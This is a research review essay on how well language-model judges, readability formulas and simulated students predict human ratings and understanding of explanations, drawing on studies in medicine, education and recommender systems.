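Medical examiners use checklists to break a broad judgment into questions about whether specific things are present. In the French role-plays in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, one student practised a consultation while another checked whether the first had, for example, asked about allergies or proposed a treatment. On 67 recorded consultations, GPT-4o-mini's checklist scores agreed only moderately with the student evaluators' scores (ICC 0.41). Agreement rose to 0.85 when the researchers counted only stations where the student talked to a patient and had no documents to analyse.

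This fits the hypothesis well. A judge can tell from a transcript whether the student asked about allergies, but probably not whether the student read an X-ray correctly. The same model's scores for how natural the conversations sounded barely correlated with people's (rank correlation 0.09). However, the sample was small and people agreed little with each other about language, which makes the contrast less clear.

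Other questions about whether an explanation contains something are much harder to judge. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated answers to 100 questions patients had sent to a health app. Each question had one answer from a physician and two from language models. The physicians agreed well on whether whole answers were correct (kappa 0.74) and relevant (0.71), but poorly on whether they communicated risks (0.24). GPT-4o, used as the judge, also agreed with the physicians less on risks than on correctness and relevance.

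Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters have to think of what the answer should have contained, which they can't find in the text. That is plausible for whole answers, but agreement on risks stayed low (0.27 to 0.43) when the physicians rated separate sentences, even under a scoring rule that passed an answer if any sampled sentence communicated a risk. The physicians may have disagreed about what counts as a risk. For example, "Take it with food" could be a warning or just an instruction.

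### Correctness in medicine

GPT-4o agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as much as they agreed with one another, and sometimes more. Correctness depends on medical knowledge that isn't in the text, so this seems to count against the hypothesis. Some caution is warranted because Bologna and colleagues compared the model with the physicians' average rating, which is easier to match than an individual's. They also used Randolph's kappa, which, like PABAK, assumes that raters who guess use every label equally often.

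This kappa can be high simply because nearly all the answers are correct. With three labels to choose from, two raters would get a kappa of about 0.86 if each marked a random 95% of the answers correct and the rest incorrect without reading them. The physicians' kappa for the correctness of single sentences was about 0.9, and answers from the three sources had average ratings between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. High agreement on such a sample doesn't show that the judge could recognise a dangerous answer.

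More detailed instructions did not consistently help the judge. When Bologna and colleagues had it rate individual sentences on a three-point scale instead of rating whole answers, agreement rose for correctness and risks but fell for relevance. When they converted the sentence ratings to a pass or fail for each answer, agreement fell on all three questions. One of the tutoring studies, by contrast, found high agreement with detailed instructions. The results differ perhaps because a sentence can be correct on its own, while its relevance depends on the rest of the answer.

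In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in their own fields, and GPT-4 compared the same pairs. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems, and the reasons it gave tended to repeat details from the answers.

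GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time about which answer was more accurate, but with the dietitians only 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that conflicting diet advice in the training data may explain the difference. But the study had only about ten questions for each aspect in each field, so the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, which may know more about both fields.

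### What is good for the reader

When asked only which answer was better, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians on 64% of pairs and with the psychologists on 60%. The dietitians agreed with each other on 75% of pairs, and the psychologists on 72%. Telling the model to act as an expert in the field raised its agreement by four percentage points.

The written reasons help explain the difference. The experts wanted answers that a client could absorb, and one psychologist liked a short answer because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. GPT-4 tended to judge more detailed answers to be clearer.

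*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 model judges with 216 people on explanations of film recommendations. The raters imagined choosing a film and scored six statements about the recommendation and its explanation, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation". The model closest to the people, a version of Grok, had an alpha of 0.45 and a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.41 with them. The people agreed much less with one another, with an alpha of at most 0.11. This low agreement would be expected if satisfaction depends on the reader, and it means that a judge can at best predict an average reader's response.

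People and models differed most clearly on scrutability, meaning whether an explanation would help someone notice when a recommendation is wrong. People gave it their highest average rating of the six statements (3.78 out of 5), while the models' average was below 3. People who rated an explanation highly on other statements also tended to rate it highly on scrutability, but the models' scrutability scores had little relation to their other scores.

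People may have answered every statement with their general impression, while the models answered the one about spotting bad recommendations more literally. Telling viewers that they will like a space film because they liked another gives them little help in spotting a bad recommendation. If the models did answer more literally, they were right to differ from people, but only a test of whether people can spot bad recommendations would settle it.

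In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied explanations of a program that classifies iris flowers from four measurements. Some explanations listed how much each measurement contributed to the classification, and others showed similar flowers. Thirty-eight people, mostly researchers and students, rated the explanations, and GPT-4o and Mistral 7B each did the task 38 times.

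Neither model's average ratings of how understandable the explanations were differed significantly from people's, for either kind of explanation. On satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trust, GPT-4o's averages differed from people's only for the similar flowers, and Mistral's only for the lists of measurements. Because these comparisons use averages, the absence of a significant difference doesn't establish that a model and people agreed on any particular explanation.

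The raters also had to identify each flower. Having an explanation affected people's accuracy but not GPT-4o's. Wang and colleagues describe this as a failure by GPT-4o to evaluate the explanations, but it may have been able to classify the flowers from the measurements alone. In either case, its own accuracy didn't show how much an explanation helped people, and it would have needed another way to estimate the benefit to a less capable reader.

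### Length

Both people and models gave higher ratings to longer explanations of films (the rank correlation between length and rating was 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models). Both also gave higher ratings to text that was harder to read. The shared preference for length alone would make their ratings correlate at roughly $0.46 \times 0.51 \approx 0.23$. Some of the agreement between model judges and people may therefore come from these preferences rather than from how well the explanations inform readers.

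Length was not the only difference between these explanations. The shortest, about one sentence each, came from a prompt that supplied only the recommender's actual reason for choosing the film. Both people and models liked these least. The explanations people liked most came from a prompt with no information about the viewer or how the recommendation was made, so the model that wrote them had to invent the viewer's tastes. Raters may have been responding to the apparent personal attention rather than the extra words. Either way, they preferred explanations based on invented tastes to those that gave the real reason, and the judges could not check from their prompt how the recommender had worked.

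Length can sway experts too. In a study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians wrote shorter answers than the two language models did. When raters scored whole answers for correctness, the physicians averaged 0.78 out of 1 and the models 0.92 and 0.93. When they scored single sentences, the physicians averaged 0.99 and the models 0.98 and 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters confused length with content. The short answers may also have left out something important, which a rater can notice in a whole answer but not in a single sentence.

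The models seemed similarly tolerant of length in the software study, where on average they passed 90% of the explanations as brief, while people passed 58%. Some explanations do need to be longer, since an explanation of a denial that has four reasons must mention all four. A judge that rewards length will therefore look accurate if most of the faulty explanations leave something out, but not if most are too long.

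### Experts and lay people

GPT-4 agreed with lay people more often than with the experts. Szymanski and colleagues recruited ten lay people for each field to compare the same answers, and the model agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields. The researchers suggest that agreement was higher because developers train models largely on lay people's preferences. They report the difference as highly significant, but if each pair of answers counts once, it amounts to four of 25 pairs in dietetics and five in mental health.

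Experts and lay people can disagree about whether an explanation is factually correct, as well as about which explanation they prefer. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues used conversations in which people asked why a program had approved a loan or predicted a risk of diabetes. Nine AI experts and 11 lay people compared replies built from fixed templates with replies from an OpenAI model. Both groups found the model's replies more coherent, plausible and useful. For factual correctness, experts rated the templates higher (4.54 against 3.82 out of 5), while lay people rated the model's replies slightly higher (3.79 against 3.59).

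The lay preference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.42), so it is safer to conclude that experts saw a difference that lay people did not. The experts had a good reason in at least one type of explanation, which described how much each input had affected the prediction, because the model sometimes misread which direction the bars in a chart represented. For this type, experts rated the model's replies 2.35 for correctness and the templates 4.55. Lay people also preferred the templates here, but by a smaller margin that wasn't significant.

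Agreement on factual correctness was low within both groups. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among lay people, even though Feustel and colleagues included only the three raters in each group who agreed most. (Many of the experts' ratings were near the top of the scale, which lowers alpha.) The study did not include a model judge, but one trained to match the lay raters would have learned to rate both kinds of reply as about equally accurate. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" on correctness therefore means little unless we know who the humans were and whether they could check the facts.

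### Whether the answer is in the text

The hypothesis explains the results for checklists and film recommendations, but not those for brevity or denied requests. Although a text's length is visible, the 12 software raters were never unanimous about an explanation's brevity, and they found it the hardest of the four criteria to judge. Whether an explanation is brief enough depends partly on who is reading it. A limit of 100 words would remove the disagreement, but it wouldn't measure whether the explanation was too long for its reader.

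Denied requests are a more serious exception. Whether acting on an explanation would work depends on the rules and the person's circumstances, and a missing reason can't be detected from the explanation alone. GPT-6 Luna still reached 0.97. The judge presumably had the rules, since they were part of the case, and could work out the answer. Models seem to judge well when they have everything they need to reach the answer, even if they have to combine several pieces of information. This isn't always enough, since Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

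It is unclear whether the high agreement on clinical correctness is another exception. GPT-4o's training may have covered enough medicine for it to check the answers without relying on the text alone. It may also have rated nearly every answer correct in a sample where nearly every answer was correct. Testing it on answers with known errors would distinguish between these explanations.

In one experiment, Arunkumar removed the outside information from a model that wrote explanations rather than judging them. Gemma-4-31B offered recourse in 97% of denials that had several reasons when it was given the rules, and in 58% when it wasn't. For public housing, the figure fell from 100% to 15%. A judge without the rules would probably have the same difficulty, and it could still give the family's explanation full marks for correctness.

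## Predicting what a less knowledgeable person will understand

A developer can put the rules for public housing into a model judge's prompt, but can rarely include what the reader of an explanation already knows. So to predict whether an explanation will inform someone, the judge has to estimate what that person knows, find the steps the explanation leaves out, and predict which of them the person can fill in.

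Suppose a leaflet about a heart tablet says, "Grapefruit blocks the enzyme that breaks down this medicine, so do not eat it during treatment." The sentence leaves out that the body gets rid of the medicine by breaking it down, so blocking the enzyme leaves more medicine in the blood. A nurse supplies this step without noticing. A bus driver may assume that a tablet, like food, has to be broken down before it can work, and conclude that grapefruit makes the tablet weaker. Both know not to eat grapefruit. But if they have just eaten one, the nurse will know that the danger is too much medicine, while the driver will think it is too little and might even take a second tablet.

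If a judge is wrong about what readers can work out, it can also be wrong about whether the leaflet helps them. Suppose people who haven't read it guess the answer to the question about the danger and are right half the time. Readers who can supply the missing step answer correctly, and the others answer wrongly. If the judge estimates that 90% of readers can supply the step, it will predict that the leaflet raises accuracy by 0.40. If the true share is 40%, the leaflet lowers accuracy by 0.10, even though everything in it is correct.

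### Readability scores

Readability formulas offer a simple way to estimate how hard a text will be. The most popular one in research on plain-language summaries, the Flesch-Kincaid formula, gives a US school grade:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The formula gives the sentence about grapefruit a grade of 6.9, which suggests that a 12-year-old could read it. The bus driver could read it too, but the driver's problem is that the sentence leaves out a step. The formula cannot detect missing steps, and it would give the same grade if "blocks" were changed to "helps", reversing the meaning.

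Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight formulas with people's ratings of how easy 60 summaries of scientific papers were to read. The correlation was 0.16 for Flesch-Kincaid, 0.37 for the best formula, which is based on how familiar the words are, and 0.45 to 0.56 for five language models using the best of three prompts. One summary shows why the formulas do badly. Most of them rated it as suitable only for college students or above, probably because of terms such as "acute respiratory distress syndrome", but people gave it 4.05 out of 5. The summary explained that the syndrome was a very serious lung disease, and a language model can take such a definition into account.

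The correlation of 0.56 comes from only 60 summaries, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.71. The ratings also measure how easy a text felt, and the bus driver might find the leaflet very easy but still misunderstand it.

Cachola and colleagues averaged the ratings over readers, which hides differences between readers. The ratings came from August, Lo and colleagues (2024). *Know Your Audience* reports their three experiments, each with about 200 online participants. Everyone read summaries at three levels of complexity. People who knew little about a topic generally had the best reading experience with the plainest version. People who knew more reported similar experiences with all three, but skipped more sections of the plainest one, most often the section on the study's limitations.

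Knowledgeable readers may have skipped more in the first two experiments because the plain summaries contained less information. But they also skipped more in the third experiment, where the plain versions were meant to explain details instead of removing them. Simplifying the text therefore had a drawback for these readers that their ratings didn't reflect. A judge won't detect this drawback if it gives each summary a single readability score or has learned to predict readers' ratings.

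### How hard students find exam questions

Predicting who can fill in a step missing from an explanation is much like predicting who can answer a question about that step. Exam boards know how many students get each question right, so researchers can check predictions about exam questions against those results.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 language models to rate the difficulty of questions from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and both parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The models saw the correct answers, so they didn't have to solve the questions. The table shows the rank correlations between the models' ratings and the questions' difficulty for real students:

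| Exam | Questions | Average of 21 models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Li and colleagues conclude that making models larger or better at reasoning does not reliably improve these predictions. Some ability is necessary, since the oldest small models did worst, with Llama 2 7B averaging 0.04. But GPT-5 was the best of all the models on the medical exam and the worst of the seven OpenAI models on SAT maths.

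The models also tended to underestimate how difficult questions were. Rank correlations don't measure this error, but it matters to anyone who needs to know how many readers won't understand an explanation.

The more capable models agreed with one another more than with the students' results. Averaging the ratings of the 14 best models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66 on SAT maths, but on the medical exam, combining the best model's ratings with those of other models made the predictions worse.

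A model's own performance is also a poor guide to what students find difficult. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were solved by more than 90% of models. The models' difficulty ratings barely predicted even their own mistakes, with an average AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

Li and colleagues then told the models to take the role of a weak, average or strong student. Each role improved some predictions and worsened others. Averaging a model's ratings over all three roles and the original prompt worked better, raising GPT-5's average correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Because the models were bad at playing the roles, Li and colleagues attribute this improvement to random errors cancelling out. When models took the exams as weak students, their scores usually changed by less than one percentage point, and GPT-4.1's score on SAT reading and writing rose from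 88.8% to 91.5%. However, the prompts said little about what a weak student knows or gets wrong, so better descriptions might have helped.

### Comparing pairs of questions

A later study got better results on medical exams by asking for comparisons. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, showed six open-weight models pairs of questions and asked which would be harder for the candidates. They then gave each question $i$ a difficulty score $d_i$ so that the scores fitted the verdicts as well as possible under the Bradley-Terry model:

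$$P(i \text{ judged harder than } j) = \frac{e^{d_i}}{e^{d_i} + e^{d_j}}$$

The best judge, Gemma 4 31B, estimated question difficulty more accurately by comparing pairs of questions than by rating each one directly. On the same medical licensing exam, its rank correlation with real difficulty was 0.42 with comparisons and 0.35 with direct ratings. On an exam for physician assistants, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.41, respectively. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a direct rating requires the judge to know how able the candidates are, while a comparison relies less on that knowledge. Most judges needed 10 to 15 comparisons per question to get nearly the full benefit.

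More comparisons did not improve a poor judge. On the physician assistants' exam, Gemma 3 27B stayed at about 0.06 however many pairs it saw. It was also highly consistent, giving the same verdict on 82% of pairs when the order of the questions changed.

Adding other information, including how confidently models answered the questions, brought the correlations to about 0.45 and 0.49 on questions held back for testing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did about as well by rating each question once (0.44 and 0.49). The best model in the study by Li and colleagues reached 0.36 on the licensing exam, so newer models may be better, but Claude Opus 5 rated only 201 of those questions and the difference could be due to chance. Even a correlation of 0.45 leaves about 80% of the variation in difficulty ranks unexplained.

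A judge could compare the missing steps of an explanation in the same way, by picking which of two steps more beginners would fail to supply. A writer could use these comparisons to decide what to explain first. Estimating how many readers would get stuck at each missing step would still take some data from real readers.

### Experts also misjudge novices

People who know something find it hard to predict the judgments of people who don't, a bias known as the curse of knowledge. In the economic experiment that introduced the term in the late 1980s, 51 business students forecast the earnings of eight companies. Other people, who had learned the actual earnings, then had to predict those forecasts. Their predictions leaned towards the actual earnings, although it would have paid them to ignore what they knew. The economists described the bias with a weight $w$. For the grapefruit leaflet, a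 simple version is

$$\text{predicted share} = w \times 1 + (1 - w) \times \text{true share}$$

where the 1 stands for the expert, who can certainly supply the missing step. At $w = 0$ the expert judges readers correctly, and at $w = 1$ the expert assumes that everybody knows the same things. If 40% of readers can supply the step, an expert with $w = 0.5$ will predict 70%.

Psychologists have found the bias in medicine, law, education and business, and warning people about it does not reduce it. Education researchers call a related problem in teachers the expert blind spot. For example, high-school maths teachers tended to expect algebra students to find word problems harder than the matching equations, but students did better on the word problems. The teachers were so fluent in algebraic notation that they overlooked how hard it is to learn.

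*The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* reports four experiments in which people studied trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know the answers. The study separates calibration, which is how close the estimates are to the true percentages, from resolution, which is how well they distinguish easy questions from hard ones. An expert who overestimates every percentage by 30 points has poor calibration but perfect resolution, and could still tell a writer which parts of a text need more explanation.

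The models that Li and colleagues tested rated questions as too easy, much as human experts would. They were also poor at ranking questions by difficulty, which the formula with a constant $w$ does not predict. Li and colleagues didn't ask teachers to rate the same questions, so their results don't show that models are worse than teachers at judging difficulty. Teachers do have the advantage of regularly seeing students get things wrong. Expert annotators who rate an explanation without meeting its readers lose much of that advantage.

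### Simulated students

One proposed remedy is a simulated student, a language model that plays a learner with limited knowledge. Researchers can test the simulated student before and after an explanation instead of guessing whether a reader will understand it. They can also try two explanations on the same student from the same starting point, which is impossible with a person who has already heard the first one.

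Having models answer as pupils of different skill levels works fairly well for predicting the difficulty of maths questions. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 631 multiple-choice questions from a US national assessment of pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. When the researchers asked models directly what percentage of pupils would answer correctly, the correlations with the true percentages were between −0.14 and 0.14. They then had each model answer every question as 300 pupils at four skill levels and counted the correct answers. Correlations rose to between 0.40 and 0.78, and three models combined reached 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the grade. The combined figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the three models that had done best.

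This success seems to conflict with the study by Li and colleagues, in which role-play failed. One likely reason is that Acquaye and colleagues described what pupils at each level can do, instead of leaving the model to decide what a weak student is like. GPT-4o's direct predictions also differed, reaching 0.55 on SAT maths but at most 0.15 on the national assessment, so the wording of the request or the choice of exam may matter a great deal.

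Being weak at maths is not enough to make a model resemble a pupil. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that models with weaker maths simulate pupils better, because strong ones struggle to reproduce realistic errors. Llama 3.3 70B, which solved 92% of the questions, did simulate pupils relatively poorly. But the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B had very different correlations (about 0.43 and above 0.70, respectively), even though they solved about the same share of the questions (81% and 83%).

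The simulated pupils were much less realistic in the mistakes they made. Their most common wrong answer matched that of real pupils on only 31% to 47% of questions, while choosing at random among three or four wrong answers would match on 25% to 33%. (Acquaye and colleagues give the chance rate as 20% to 25%, but they count the correct answer among the options.) To help the bus driver, a writer needs to know that the driver thinks grapefruit weakens the tablet, and simulated pupils like these would be an unreliable way to find that out.

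Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, found a similar weakness in conversation. They gave models the start of real online maths lessons with middle-school students and compared each model's next reply with the real student's. When the student had made an error, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same error only 2% of the time. Smaller models trained on real lessons did so 5% to 8% of the time. Even giving GPT-4.1 a summary of how the student behaved in that same lesson raised its rate only to 19%.

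Prompted models also gave too many correct answers and wrote too much. Asked whether they were happy to enter an answer, one real student typed "yes", while a prompted model replied in a punctuated sentence and named the option. It would be unfair to expect perfect predictions, since the same student might reply differently on another day, and Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that the highest achievable score is unknown. But a simulated student that answers correctly too often will make explanations look better than they are.

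### Learning from any feedback

A simulated student also has to learn for the right reasons. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested this by giving models a wrong answer to defend and then three kinds of feedback. Suppose a student adds ½ and ¼ by adding the tops and the bottoms. Targeted feedback says to find a common denominator, misaligned feedback addresses a different mistake, perhaps about multiplication, and generic feedback just says to try again. If $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of simulated students who switch to the correct answer after each kind, the "selective flip score" is

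$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

A student who needed the targeted advice would score close to 1. With a basic prompt on arithmetic problems, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed its answer after 96% of targeted, 94% of misaligned and 93% of generic feedback, for a score of 0.02. Across seven models, the highest score with any prompt was 0.14, and stronger models tended to score lower. They solved the problem again as soon as they learned that the answer was wrong, so a tutor practising on them would find that nearly any comment worked.

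The test was demanding because the prompt gave the model the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. In another experiment, the models first explained the wrong answer. Several gave reasoning that fitted the misconception well, then abandoned it after any feedback. Real students also sometimes correct a careless mistake when told to try again, so the ideal score is probably below 1, though Do and colleagues did not measure how far below.

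Training raised the score by as much as 0.55 for one small model, but the training examples came from GPT-4o-mini and followed the researchers' rules about how a student should respond. The trained model therefore learned those rules instead of how real students behave. *StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulator on the records of one real learner and tests it on other records from the same person. It does not establish how closely a simulator matches what that person would do after a tutor's guidance, which would require controlled studies with real students.

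### EducationQ

*EducationQ* (Shi, Liang and Xu, 2025) compared 14 language models as teachers of a simulated student. The student, Llama 3.1 70B, answered 1,498 difficult multiple-choice questions, discussed each one with the teacher for five rounds, and then answered it again. The teacher knew whether the first answer was right but couldn't see the options. The best teacher was Llama 3.1 70B itself, which raised the student's accuracy by 11.0 percentage points. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro came second with 7.5.

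A model might have an advantage when teaching a copy of itself, perhaps because its explanations leave out just the steps that the copy can supply. Shi and colleagues checked this on 198 of the questions by changing the student. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

| Student | Llama 3.1 70B teaching | Qwen 2.5 72B teaching | Mistral Nemo teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.6 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
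| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8.6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

The teachers ranked in the same order with all three students. Llama's lead over Qwen was almost constant, at nine, eight and nine questions, so Llama gained little from teaching itself. This is good evidence against a simple bias towards copies. But the students are language models with broad knowledge, and they may all be able to fill gaps that would stop a beginner. Llama got 47% of these questions right before any teaching, while people from outside the field get fewer than a third right.

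Some of the gain may also have come from hints that the first answer was wrong. The teachers knew it was wrong, so even a vague question from them could have prompted the student to solve the problem again, as in the experiments by Do and colleagues. A second attempt does not always help, since Mistral Nemo gained nothing from its own teaching. Testing a teacher that only said "try again" would show how much a second attempt alone helps the stronger students. The second test also repeated the same questions, so the gains don't show whether a student could apply the lesson to new ones.

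### When one model plays several parts

EducationQ used an answer key to decide whether the student had learned. The risk is greater when a model judge decides, especially if it comes from the same family as the student. Suppose one model writes the grapefruit leaflet, plays the reader and judges the reader's understanding. When writing, it leaves out what happens when the body breaks down the medicine. When reading, it fills in that step from its training, and when judging, it finds the reader's reasoning complete. The writer, reader and judge agree because they have the same knowledge, so their agreement isn't evidence that the bus driver would understand the leaflet.

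Using different model families helps only if they make different mistakes, and the agreement among capable models about exam difficulty suggests that they often don't. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) list this circularity, faked confusion and knowledge that the student shouldn't have among five hazards of simulated students, all of which make the tutor look better. Of the 88 AI tutoring studies they examined, 14 used simulated students and 10 measured learning in people.

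Adak and colleagues argue that researchers should validate a simulated student for each use, since one that can rank questions by difficulty may be useless for evaluating a tutor. A simulated student used to evaluate explanations has to improve after explanations that help real people and stay confused after those that don't. Checking this requires testing real people with both kinds of explanation. Researchers can use the same results to check a model judge directly, so a simulated student is worth the extra work only if it predicts those results better than the judge does.

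## Whether highly rated explanations are understood

A model judge's agreement with people's ratings is evidence of what readers understand only if those ratings track understanding. To check this, researchers have to test people after an explanation and compare the results with the ratings. Few have done so, and their results conflict.

### Why agreement does not carry over

Suppose a judge's scores for a set of explanations have a correlation of 0.7 with an expert's, and the expert's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with how well readers do on a test afterwards. It is tempting to multiply the two and expect a correlation of 0.21 between the judge's scores and the test results. That is right only if the things that sway the judge but not the expert have nothing to do with readers' understanding. Without that assumption, the limits are

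$$r_{JE}\,r_{EU} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{JE}^2)(1-r_{EU}^2)} = 0.21 \pm 0.68$$

where $r_{JE}$ is the correlation between judge and expert, and $r_{EU}$ the one between expert and understanding. The correlation between the judge's scores and understanding may therefore be anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.89.

The low end could arise if the judge and the expert both reward accuracy, but the judge also rewards elaborate detail that confuses readers. The high end could arise if the judge penalizes undefined terms that the expert overlooks because they already know them. Both extremes are unlikely, because the differences between the judge's ratings and the expert's would all have to favor what helps readers, or all favor what hinders them. But the judge's agreement with the expert can't rule them out. The judge's ratings are certain to correlate positively with understanding only if the squares of the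 two known correlations add up to more than 1. If the expert's ratings correlate with understanding at 0.3, the judge's ratings would have to correlate with the expert's at more than 0.95.

A judge that agrees with one group of raters may not agree with another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores with the ratings that two groups of people gave the same 1,600 summaries. The scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd workers. The crowd workers' average ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random. The experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did, and making the judge 64 times larger did not close the gap between its agreement with the experts and its agreement with the crowd workers.

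### Plain-language summaries of medical research

Many medical journals publish a summary of each article for people without medical training. For *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) took 50 abstracts that already had a human-written summary of this kind and had GPT-4 write six more for each, each with a different prompt. One prompt set no goal, four each asked for one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the abstract), and one asked for all four.

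The readers were 150 American crowd workers without medical training, and each saw only one of the seven versions. After reading a summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and results, and rated how simple and coherent the text was. They then wrote down what they remembered without looking back at the text. Finally, they compared the summary with the original abstract and rated its informativeness, faithfulness and added background information.

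Readers rated the seven versions about equally. The only significant difference was a lower rating for background on GPT-4's "informative" version. But readers answered the multiple-choice questions significantly more accurately after reading the human-written summaries. Readability formulas, by contrast, rated all of GPT-4's versions as easier. Recall did not differ significantly between versions, although the paper's discussion lists it among the measures that favoured the human-written summaries.

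The ratings were not useless, however. Guo and colleagues calculated how much a reader's accuracy rose when a rating, or one of ten automatic metrics, rose by one standard deviation:

| Score | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Readers' five ratings | 3.7 (simplicity) to 4.8 (faithfulness) |
| QAEval, which tests whether a program can answer questions from the summary | 3.9 |
| Two measures of how well the sentences fit together | 3.2 and 3.3 |
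| Three other model-based metrics | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Four metrics that count words shared with other texts | −1.6 to 0.7 |

Only the readers' ratings and QAEval were statistically significant. QAEval takes its questions from a trusted reference text, so it resembles the test the readers took, which may be why it did best. But the two measures of coherence narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), so the study is weak evidence that QAEval is much better.

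A reader's rating thus had a correlation of only about 0.11 to 0.14 with the same reader's accuracy. However, the highest correlation that any score for the text could have achieved may also have been low. With only three questions, luck had a large effect on individual accuracy, which had a standard deviation of about 34 points. Suppose the summaries' true effects on accuracy had a standard deviation of just 5 points. A judge whose scores matched these effects exactly would show a change of 5 points in the table and a correlation of about 0.15 with individual readers' results. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the same judge would show a change of 15, and everything in the table would look weak by comparison. The study had too few readers per summary to tell these cases apart.

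Readers rated simplicity and coherence just after answering the questions, so people who had struggled with the questions may have given the text lower ratings as a result. Researchers normally collect ratings from people who never took a test, and those ratings might predict understanding less well.

### How far the result can be trusted

In the comparison between human-written and model-written summaries, 150 people were split across seven versions. Only about 21 people on average read each version, so a few careless workers could have shifted its results. Some workers do seem to have been careless. People who called themselves experts on a topic got all three answers wrong in 51% of their responses, compared with 13% for people who had never encountered the topic. Guessing among four options would get all three wrong 42% of the time.

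Guo and colleagues applied strict quality checks when they related ratings to accuracy, but not when they compared the versions. The checks removed anyone who failed an attention question or whose completion time was in the fastest or slowest quarter, which left 459 of 1,346 responses. They excluded the slowest quarter even though people who took longer tended to score higher.

Readers could see the summary while they answered the questions, so the test partly measured how quickly they could find an answer. The human-written summaries were the shortest, which may have helped. Another model, Llama 3, wrote the questions, which were the same for every version. If it worked from the human-written summaries, those had a further advantage. No group answered the questions without a summary, so the study can show that one version left readers better informed than another, but not how much any of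 them raised accuracy.

GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones may write better summaries. More importantly, none of the ten metrics involved asking a language model how understandable a summary was. The study is strong evidence against metrics that count shared words, but a model asked to judge the summaries might have done better or worse than the readers' own ratings.

### Summaries that were both better liked and better understood

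*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024), a study of general science, found the opposite about who writes more clearly. It compared the short "significance statements" that scientists write for the journal *PNAS* with statements GPT-4 wrote from the same papers' abstracts. In the last of several experiments, 250 Americans each read five statements, some by scientists and some by GPT-4.

Readers rated GPT-4's statements 1.1 points clearer on a seven-point scale and reported understanding more of them. They also summarised the research more accurately in their own words. On a multiple-choice question about each paper, the advantage was smaller (roughly 65% correct against 60%) and could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

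The evidence that people understood more therefore rests mostly on their written summaries, which GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored. Neither model was told which statement each person had read, but they may still have given higher scores to summaries that used GPT-4's phrasing than to those that used a scientist's. People would have to score the same summaries to settle this.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. *PNAS* asks for statements that a scientist from another field can follow, whereas the medical summaries were for the public. Markowitz also chose the 20 pairs of statements that differed most in how many common words they used. When one text is much harder than the other, readers can easily tell, and their ratings and test results are likely to favour the same text. The medical summaries differed less, and readers' impressions did not show which version served them best.

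What people are rating also matters. Readers of GPT-4's statements rated the scientists as slightly less intelligent than readers of the original statements did (5.07 against 5.24 out of 7). A judge that had learned to predict this rating would score the original statements higher, even though people understood them less.

Yue Guo, who led the study of medical summaries, also worked on *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later study in which ratings and understanding rose together. Fifty people without medical training each read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. They then asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about each of three other reviews, and read a summary that the model had tailored to their questions. They understood the tailored summaries better and rated them higher.

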